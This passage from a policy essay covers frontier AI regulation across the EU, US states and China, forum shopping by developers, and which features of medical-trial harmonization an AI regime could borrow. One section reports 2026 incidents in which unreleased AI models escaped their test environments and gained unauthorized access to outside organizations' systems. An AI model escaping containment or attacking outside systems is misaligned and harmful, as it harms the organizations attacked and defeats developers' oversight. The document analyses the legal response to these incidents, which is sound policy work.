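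American states have passed the other main binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. All these developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the law explicitly requires these larger developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

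New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could check information that the other two laws mostly rely on companies to report about themselves.

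China has no general AI law. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China but exclude companies that develop or use models without offering them to the public there. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those standards become binding, they could also cover internal use.

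| Rule | Legal force | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Developing or deploying a frontier model |
| Hiroshima code | Voluntary | Developing an advanced AI system |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Placing a model on the EU market, which may include some internal use |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Training a frontier model, with further duties on release and on large developers' internal use |
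| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 2027 | Being a large frontier developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 2027 | Being a large frontier developer |
| China's 2023 measures | Binding | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China |

Talks between the United States and China have done little to bring these rules together. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which limits one use of AI but not its development. In an argument about copying rather than safety, Chinese officials at talks in July 2026 defended distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's outputs, as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

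### Ways around the rules

**Training elsewhere** does not by itself avoid either law. The EU's rule depends on where a developer offers its model, so a company that trains in Texas and sells in Paris is covered. SB 53 depends on training but does not specify where it must take place, so a Californian company cannot avoid the law by using a data centre in another state. The company itself would have to leave California, and it might still be covered if it kept doing business there.

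**Using a model internally** is more promising for a developer because it can benefit greatly from the model without selling it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Google DeepMind used its coding agent AlphaEvolve to improve its data centres, chip design and the training of its own models. A developer whose best model speeds up its research may prefer to keep that model from competitors anyway.

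The EU's position on internal use is unclear. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The EU exempts other purely internal processes in an explanatory recital to the Act, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Courts can use a recital as guidance, but it cannot override the law's articles.

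Pistillo argues that the articles themselves cover most internal use. They apply to a developer that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, and a general-purpose model built into such a system counts as placed on the market. This reading is plausible, but a developer could respond by letting only its staff in San Francisco use the model. Pistillo's argument would then depend on whether anyone in the EU, such as an employee in Dublin, used the model's output.

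**Withholding a product** from one market is lawful and easy. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its models that handle images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation, and the Llama 3.2 licence denied people and companies based there the right to use those models directly. If another company later builds such a model into a product for the EU, that company becomes the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. It then takes on duties for a model it did not train. Withholding a model does not protect Europeans from it, because someone elsewhere can still use it to attack a European computer network.

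**Releasing weights from another country** is harder for regulators to deal with. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The law firm Freshfields lists public repositories among the ways of placing a model on the EU market, and the Act's exemptions for open models do not apply to those with systemic risk. A Chinese company that publishes such a model for Europeans to download therefore has the same duties as OpenAI. But a fine would be hard to collect if the company had no staff or revenue in Europe, and withdrawing the model would not delete existing copies. Scannell told MLex that a market restriction might not matter if the model stayed online.

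Only training or releasing a model abroad can be forum shopping, because only these involve choosing a country. A developer can also avoid the rules without moving work abroad, by keeping a model in-house or not releasing it in Europe. Even if every country adopted common rules that applied on release, those rules would not cover internal use.

### The agents that escaped and the research exemption

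In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Another incident, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, became public around the start of September.

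By 7 September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

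On 9 October the European Commission convened its panel of scientific advisers to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

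The companies' best defence is that the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI said its models were unreleased. On this reading, an escape does not count as a release, because the developer has not supplied the model to anyone. The AI Office would then have no case, though the victims could still rely on ordinary laws against hacking.

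The opposite reading can draw on three arguments, of uneven strength:

- **Real-world testing.** The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents affected real systems. But the Act defines such a test as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an accident.
- **Internal use.** The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market. Pistillo's analysis gives only partial support. He argues that the Act covers internal deployment, but accepts that testing before any deployment probably falls outside it. His argument would help the Commission only if the companies were already using the models for their own work.
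- **Duties throughout a model's life.** A developer that sells a model in the EU must assess and reduce its risks during development too. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The argument from lifelong duties is the strongest because it does not require treating a failed test as a product launch. But it has the awkward consequence that a developer who never brought the model to the EU would have no such duties, even if the model had attacked a European company.

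Another exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Union distinguishes this from product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law that looks at the scale and purpose of the work. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw under controlled conditions would count as scientific research, while work to make the next commercial model more capable would not. He concedes that the line is blurry, since a learning method discovered in pure research could become the basis of a product. Still, a company could hardly claim the exemption for a model it plans to sell.

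Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. His policy argument is good, but the wording of the exemption weighs against his reading. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, said that the Act needs updating if the exemption is as broad as some fear, and that the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately does not give companies enough legal certainty. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

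Medical rules concentrate on research because a trial exposes people to risk before anyone knows whether a treatment works. The AI Act, by contrast, mostly treats research as the safe stage and release as the dangerous one. Agents that can attack outsiders during a test make that assumption much harder to defend.

### Have AI developers moved to escape safety rules?

The best-known reactions to AI rules are threats and delayed launches. In May 2023 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and it later opened an office in Dublin. Google excluded the EU when it expanded access to its chatbot Bard that May, then launched it there in July after talks with the Irish data protection regulator. Google's delay, like Meta's decision to withhold models, affected where people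 could use a product, not where the company developed it. Data protection law also played a large part in these disputes, so they are poor evidence of how developers respond to safety rules.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos five months after the company announced it, but to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Anthropic had agreed to this in principle in June, more than three months before the agency began testing. The delay may have had other causes, so it would be wrong to count it as an attempt to avoid EU rules without knowing the reason.

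Some developers have moved their training abroad, though because of export controls rather than safety rules. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia to use Nvidia chips that US controls kept out of China. This shows that large developers can train abroad when they have enough to gain, but not that they would do so to avoid publishing a safety framework, which is a much smaller burden than doing without the best chips.

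None of these cases involves a frontier developer moving its training or staff because of a safety law. However, the evidence is limited mostly to public statements and press reports, and a company could choose a lenient location for its next project without telling anyone. The binding laws are also too new to have had much effect on where companies build data centres, which take years to plan.

Future counts of data centres will be as hard to interpret as counts of drug trials. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on data centre permits, a few months before the RAISE Act takes effect. If developers build fewer data centres in New York in 2027, the moratorium could explain the drop even if the Act did not affect their decisions.

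### What keeps developers where they are

Training a frontier model requires many advanced chips, in one place or a few closely connected ones, and enough electricity to run them. Experts consulted by the European Commission called computing infrastructure and energy the most urgent priorities for building frontier AI in Europe over the next two years. They also named capital, legal certainty about training data, and attracting and keeping talent. A developer leaving the United States would face many of the same obstacles, and lenient rules would supply none of these things except perhaps legal certainty.

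Staff may be harder to move than equipment. Frontier developers compete for a small number of experienced researchers, many of whom live around San Francisco or London and could join a competitor without moving. A developer that relocated to avoid a safety law would risk losing some of them, including those who support the law.

Export controls have added a political constraint on relocation. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later required licences for exporting them to many other countries. A developer that wanted to move to a lenient country might therefore have needed the US government's permission to equip its data centre, whatever the host government offered.

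The US government has since loosened some of these controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a planned rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries. That month, companies including OpenAI announced a very large data centre campus in the United Arab Emirates, and in November the administration approved chip exports to Emirati and Saudi companies. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China its H200, a more powerful chip than it had been allowed to sell there. These decisions were about trade and diplomacy, but they increased the number of places where someone could train a large model.

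The Emirati campus would make it easier for developers to move later, because it would provide chips and power in a country with its own rules. A gap between countries' safety rules that is too small to matter today could then become worth exploiting. This does not make the project forum shopping, since developers have obvious reasons to want cheap energy and Gulf investment.

The need for chips and power restricts training a model more than running it. Running a model for a small team takes far less hardware than training it, and a developer can copy the weights to another country if export and security rules allow. A government that controls the largest data centres can influence who trains the next frontier model, but it has much less control over models whose weights are already public.

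## Which features a frontier AI regime could borrow

A feature that discourages forum shopping in medicine might also do so in AI, depending largely on how much of a model's value comes from internal use.

### When most of a model's value is internal

As in the drug example, compliance costs 20 at home and 5 abroad, and moving costs 5, so a developer saves 10 by moving. Suppose its next model will be worth 100, with 85 coming from internal use, such as speeding up the company's own research, and 5 from selling access in each of three countries. If only the home country bars models developed under weaker rules, the developer loses 5 by moving (L = 5). It therefore leaves, whereas the drug company stayed because it would have lost 90 to save 10. Better inspection would not help, because L is only 5 even if the regulator catches every case.

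These numbers are invented, and 5 is probably too low for a company that needs paying customers to fund its training. L also grows if countries act together, so if all three apply the same condition, L is 15 and the developer stays. This is a good argument for common market rules in AI, but it weakens as internal use becomes a larger share of a model's value.

A duty triggered by training, such as having to test a model before anyone uses it, covers the internal use that a market condition misses. A developer can still avoid one country's duty by training in another, unless the duty follows the developer abroad or the other country adopts it too. In either case, the cost of compliance abroad rises from 5 to 20, so the developer stays because moving would leave it 5 worse off, even if L is 0. The two countries' rules need not match exactly. With L at 5, compliance abroad only has to cost 10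 for the developer to stay.

Export limits on chips make it harder for developers to avoid a standard by moving. If the countries that supply advanced chips export them only to places that apply the standard, a developer that moves elsewhere has to find hardware some other way, and probably wait for it.

| Change | Saved by moving | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country bars models developed under weaker rules | 10 | 5 | Leaves |
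| Three countries bar them together | 10 | 15 | Stays |
| The same training duty applies abroad | −5 | 5 | Stays |
| Chip limits raise the cost of moving from 5 to 15 | 0 | 5 | Stays |

Chip limits do little about a model that already exists. A developer could train a model at home, copy the weights to a country with looser rules and use it there. A duty on training models would therefore also need conditions on where the weights may go afterwards.

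### A short text of principles

An AI counterpart to the Declaration of Helsinki might be a few pages long. Developers would weigh a model's risks against its benefits before training it and again before using it, and an independent reviewer would check their judgment. Developers would also protect the model's weights, report serious incidents and stop if the risks proved too high. Separate technical rules would specify which tests to run.

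The Declaration of Helsinki gained influence because bodies with power over researchers adopted it, but the FDA dropped it after the WMA tightened its rule on control groups. An AI text could avoid that mistake by leaving test design to others, but fewer bodies would have the power over researchers to put it into effect. AI researchers don't need a licence to work, so they can't lose one for breaching a code, as doctors can. Legislatures would have to do most of what medical associations and ethics committees did for the Declaration.

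The principle of consent would not transfer to AI. Participants in a drug trial agree to its risks, but an escaped or misused model could harm people who have not agreed to the risk, and no committee can ask them all. The nearest substitute is a decision by a public authority accountable to them, but a national authority is accountable only to people in its own country.

Host countries have less incentive to prevent dangerous AI training runs than dangerous drug trials. Most of the people harmed by a drug trial live where it takes place, so the host government has some reason to prevent that harm. If a country with 1% of the world's population hosts a dangerous training run, and the harm spreads evenly, it bears about 1% of the harm and keeps all of the investment.

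Such a text may be too vague to constrain anyone, but its principles can still be useful in cases that detailed rules don't settle. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that agreements on norms may produce only the appearance of a shared position. The Seoul commitments, under which each company chooses its own limits, suggest that this worry is justified. When AI agents attacked outside systems during tests in 2026, however, it was unclear whether the EU's exemption for research protected their developers. An agreed principle that duties begin when outsiders are at risk would have given regulators a reason to read the exemption narrowly.

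The review also cites Nora von Ingersleben's finding that experts from rivals such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. In medicine, the principles came in 1964 and the main technical body in 1990. For AI, the technical work may have to come first. This is another reason to keep the technical standards and the principles in separate texts, so that a dispute over principles does not delay agreement on tests.

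### Drafting with industry, adoption by regulators

A frontier AI regime could borrow ICH's procedure fairly directly. Experts from developers and government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would draft a rule by consensus, and regulators alone would adopt it. ICH could work this way because regulators had their own experts and companies wanted to stop repeating tests.

AI partly meets both conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies will prefer some harmonization among the institutes that test their models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says that the institutes have strong technical expertise, and that this expertise is mostly lacking in the joint AI committee of two general standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the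 International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

Industry's role is riskier in AI than in medicine because there are so few frontier developers. ICH's trade associations represent many companies with different products. In AI, a handful of developers could supply most of the people who understand the newest models, and each might favor tests that its own models pass. Abraham and Reed thought that regulators and large drug companies had loosened safety tests together, even though the drug industry has more companies.

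Letting only regulators vote is not enough protection, because they cannot improve a draft they do not understand. A better safeguard is to evaluate a change before adopting it, as ICH did for years before it relaxed its rule on long rat studies. AI regulators could insist on running a new, cheaper test alongside the old one on several models before accepting it as a replacement, though they would have to work much faster than ICH did.

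Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that writing a good rule may require secret knowledge, a difficulty that ICH hardly faced. A threshold set in arithmetic operations becomes outdated when better algorithms achieve more with each operation. But a developer that tells an international group about a tenfold gain in efficiency risks revealing it to competitors and hostile governments too. A government could recommend a threshold without giving the technical reasons, although Trager and colleagues admit that this may persuade fewer people. Regulators could also estimate the gain without seeing the algorithm, by comparing how much computing a model used with how well it performs.

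ICH's pace is the feature least worth copying. Almost nine years passed between the second revision of E6 and the third taking effect in the EU. ISO and IEC typically revise their standards every five years. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) calls for a much faster process for formal AI standards.

Annexes help because they let a body change the details without reopening the whole text. ICH finished Annex 2 of the E6 guideline 17 months after the main text, but even that is slow for AI, where a developer might release several models in the same period. An AI regime could put the duty to test in its main text and let regulators update the list of tests every few months. Developers would then know less about which tests they will face at the end of a long training run. That is a real drawback, but the tests on a fixed list would soon be out of date.

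### Core rules as the price of entry

ICH admits a regulator only after it has implemented three guidelines. The AI equivalents might require developers to give notice of large training runs, report serious incidents and protect their models' weights. New members would adopt the remaining rules over several years.

Trager and colleagues propose a tougher version, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short.

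Certification would probably also depend on whether a country's rules achieve certain results. This would correct the main weakness of ICH's entry condition, which a regulator can meet by publishing a guideline that it rarely enforces. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already assesses countries this way, on 11 outcomes.

In international agreements, each country usually prefers to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator, so nobody does it. The proposal has an optional feature to address this problem. The organization would certify a country only after it had written the trade restrictions into its own law. Punishment would then follow automatically unless a government acted to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch, and that the exit of one important country could lead others to abandon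 it.

ICH's membership condition worked because regulators wanted to be members. Access to advanced chips would be a much stronger incentive than a vote on ICH's guidelines, but the countries with the most important developers might not qualify. In the United States, binding rules on frontier developers come from the states, and China has no general AI law. Excluding both countries would leave the club with few frontier developers to govern, but admitting them on easier terms would make it hard to demand more of other countries.

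A frontier AI regime could start with a small group of members and then expand, as ICH did and as Trager and colleagues suggest. This was unfair to ICH's newer members, who had to accept rules that the founders had written. The founders of an AI regime would at least have to follow their own rules, and the US government probably could not promise to do so without a new federal law.

### One safety file for several regulators

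Drug regulators in ICH use a common format for marketing applications, so a company can reuse much of one application with all of them. An AI developer could likewise describe its model, tests, safeguards and incidents once, and send the same file to the EU's AI Office, California and any other authority that required it.

A common file works in medicine because regulators mostly agree on what its tests measure, but there is no such agreement on tests for dangerous AI capabilities. ITU points out that developers often test for abilities they hope not to find, such as helping to build a weapon, which is different from verifying that a model is safe. A model may fail such a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not know how to bring it out.

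Suppose one in five models has a certain dangerous capability. A test detects it in 60% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes the test still has about a 9% chance of having the capability (0.08 ÷ 0.88). If three regulators each ran a different test of the same quality, and the tests failed independently, three clean results would reduce the chance to about 1.6%. If all three relied on one test in a shared file, it would stay at 9%. Real tests share blind spots, so the gain from running several would be smaller, but rarely zero.

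Regulators should therefore accept the same file but remain free to reach their own decisions. Companies could object that national tests would bring back the duplication ICH was founded to remove. But the repeated tests ICH removed gave regulators little new information, whereas a second test of a frontier model may reveal something the first one missed. Because there are so few frontier models, the extra cost would also probably be small compared with the cost of training them.

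Regulators can agree on how developers should report tests before they agree on what counts as safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state what results would have significantly changed their conclusions. For full credit, they must also state whether they committed to that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. This makes it harder for a developer to raise the threshold after seeing a worrying score, but it does not improve a poor test.

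### Market access and shared inspection

Under an AI version of the acceptance condition, a developer could sell a model only if the developer had followed the standard since training began, wherever the training took place. The EU's AI Act already comes close to this, but developers do not need approval before using a model internally.

Governments could require frontier AI developers to get permission before going ahead. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider this kind of approval regulation, but it gives seven recommendations to pursue first, three of them urgent, implying that governments were not ready in 2024. Even with better preparation, developers could avoid some approval requirements by moving. A company that left Europe would still need approval to sell there, but it could move its internal use of AI elsewhere. A requirement for approval before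 internal use would therefore bind only developers that stayed, unless other countries had the same requirement.

Trager and colleagues' import ban could recover some of this lost leverage because it would cover goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, as well as the models themselves. Suppose 40 of the 85 the developer gains from internal use comes from designing products it sells at home. A ban on those products would raise L from 5 to 45, and the developer would stay.

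But customs officers cannot tell by looking at a medicine or a microchip whether an unapproved model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Governments could make large importers declare which models they and their suppliers used, with heavy penalties for lying. This might work for a developer that sells its own products, but it would hardly work if the model had improved the software of a supplier's supplier.

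Inspection is the one area where an AI regime would have a clear advantage over drug regulation. Drug regulators can visit only a small share of trial sites, but there are so few frontier developers that inspectors could visit them all and even station staff at each.

Sharing those inspections would be harder. Inspectors who see how a company trains its models could learn secrets valuable to its competitors and to other governments. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that each country inspect its own companies and that the international organization check the country's regulator. Smaller countries could ask the organization to inspect companies for them. They also observe that the most powerful countries had broadly similar interests in aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI diverge more.

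Even the FDA and EMA do not fully rely on each other's inspections, so it is hard to imagine the United States and China relying on each other's inspections of domestic developers. Allies could at least share inspection reports, and rivals might share warnings about incidents.

### Registration before training begins

A developer could register a large training run before starting it, just as researchers are supposed to register a trial before recruiting anyone. The entry would list who is responsible, where the run will take place, how much computing it will use, which tests will follow, and what results would make the developer stop.

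*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries that follow compatible international standards, and cites the FDA's registries, including the one for clinical trials, as examples. Developers would not need a licence, but they would report each model's size, training data, computing, security and test results, and check their entries twice a year. They would not have to register a model until they were ready to deploy it publicly, so a model kept for internal use might never appear.

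Trager and colleagues' version starts earlier, with developers sending their national regulator information about the data, hardware and training method before any training run above a threshold. The threshold they suggest, 10²⁴ operations, is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's, which shows how quickly such numbers become outdated. They expected regulators to have to adjust it.

Journals make medical researchers register their trials. AI developers face no such requirement from journals, but they need data centres, which could help enforce registration. Trager and colleagues propose licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, forbidding them to serve unlicensed developers and requiring them to report customers who train frontier models. A developer could not then avoid registration by staying quiet. However, many large developers own their data centres,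 so regulators would also need to check chip purchases.

A developer could try to stay below the limit by splitting a run among several smaller data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest that the reports on customers would help expose this. A split run would still be easier to hide than a run in one place, particularly if some of the data centres were in countries outside the agreement.

Developers are likely to object more strongly to disclosure, since an entry made before training would reveal their plans to competitors. McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be confidential for this reason. But China's registry helped expose He Jiankui's experiment because a journalist could read it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the developer's name, the date, the location and the approximate size of the run, and to keep the technical details with the regulator. Outsiders could then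 ask why a data centre full of chips had no entry.

### One training run in three possible countries

A developer plans a training run of 10²⁷ operations. With 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run would take about four months. The developer can train the model in its home country, in an allied country or in a country outside the agreement (the outsider). The costs below are invented and use the same units as before.

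The home country applies the full standard from the start of training, and complying there costs the developer 20. The ally has adopted the same text, so the home country accepts its models, but the ally applies the requirements only at release. Moving to the ally costs 3 and complying there costs 11. Moving to the outsider costs 5 and complying there costs 5, and the developer would also lose sales worth 5 because the home country bars the model.

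| Rules in force | Home | Ally | Outsider | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access tied to the standard | 20 | 14 | 15 | Ally |
| The ally also applies its duties from the start of training | 20 | 23 | 15 | Outsider |
| Chip limits also add 10 to the cost of moving to the outsider | 20 | 23 | 25 | Home |
| The ally also offers cheaper power, worth 6 | 20 | 17 | 25 | Ally |

If market access is the only measure, the developer goes to the ally. The ally has adopted the common text but applies it late, which is the same weakness that a lax member creates in ICH. When the ally closes that gap, the developer goes to the outsider instead. Chip limits alone would not have been enough either, because locating in the ally would still have cost only 14. The developer stays at home only when both measures are in place. In the last row, it moves for cheap power, which is not forum shopping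 because the two countries have equally strict rules.

In that last case, the developer would register the run with the ally's regulator, and the data centre would check the entry before providing any chips. After training, the developer would test the model before its own staff could use it for research. It would send one file to both countries. The home regulator could add its own test, and the two regulators would share what their inspectors found.

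Rivalry could upset this arrangement. If the outsider considered frontier AI a strategic priority, it could subsidize the developer. In the last row, a subsidy above 8 would make the outsider the cheapest location. Governments seldom have a comparable military reason to attract a drug trial, so medical harmonization did not have to withstand this kind of competition. The outsider could also build up its own chip supply, which would eliminate the extra cost of moving there.

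### What has happened to existing proposals

*International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- responding to emergencies
- carrying out joint research
- distributing benefits and access

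The review finds that most of the proposals are vague about how the institution would work. Many of the enforcement proposals use the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Critics cited in the review point out that the agency began in 1957 but did not gain its strongest inspection powers until 1997, so this precedent, like ICH, was also slow to develop.

The review's discussion does not mention ICH, the Declaration of Helsinki, the CIOMS guidelines or WHO's genome editing registry, even among the 24 examples it describes as promising but neglected. The most similar documents it names are UNESCO's declarations on genetics and bioethics and guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research. Searches found no other proposals to model AI governance on the four medical instruments, although some may exist. McKernon and colleagues come closest by citing the FDA's registries.

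The medical bodies have worked on AI, but only within medicine. In January 2026, the FDA and EMA agreed on common principles for using AI in drug development (Ropes & Gray, *Black boxes, white coats and red tape*, 2026). CIOMS published guidance on AI in drug safety monitoring at the end of 2025 (Bryant, *Has AI Forever Changed Governance Around PV Technology Use?*, 2026). *The Declaration of Helsinki Must Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Armitage, 2025) criticizes the 2024 Declaration for not dealing explicitly with AI, but the paper is about AI in medical research. None of this work covers the training of a general-purpose model.

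Trager and colleagues' organization was still a proposal in March 2025, when *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) listed it alongside other ideas for developing international standards. They had wanted governments to agree on milestones at a global summit and settle the regime's structure within six months of the summit.

Governments have come closer to the three models in the 2024 paper on safety institutes, though nobody has shown that they were following it. The paper compares which countries might write standards together:

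| Model | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration, mostly US allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
| All members of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

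The international network of safety institutes resembles the first model, but its first guidance covers how to run automated tests and does not set safety thresholds. The third model already had an institution, the joint committee, which in August 2024 had 39 participating members, 31 published AI standards and another 35 in development. Most were general and not specific to frontier models.

The second model looked the least likely, but part of it has begun. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to government statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The 2024 paper suggested a similar use for cooperation between the two countries.

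The US and China are still far from a common standard. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while the two governments discussed them. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange limited to pre-release testing could leave out models that developers never release.
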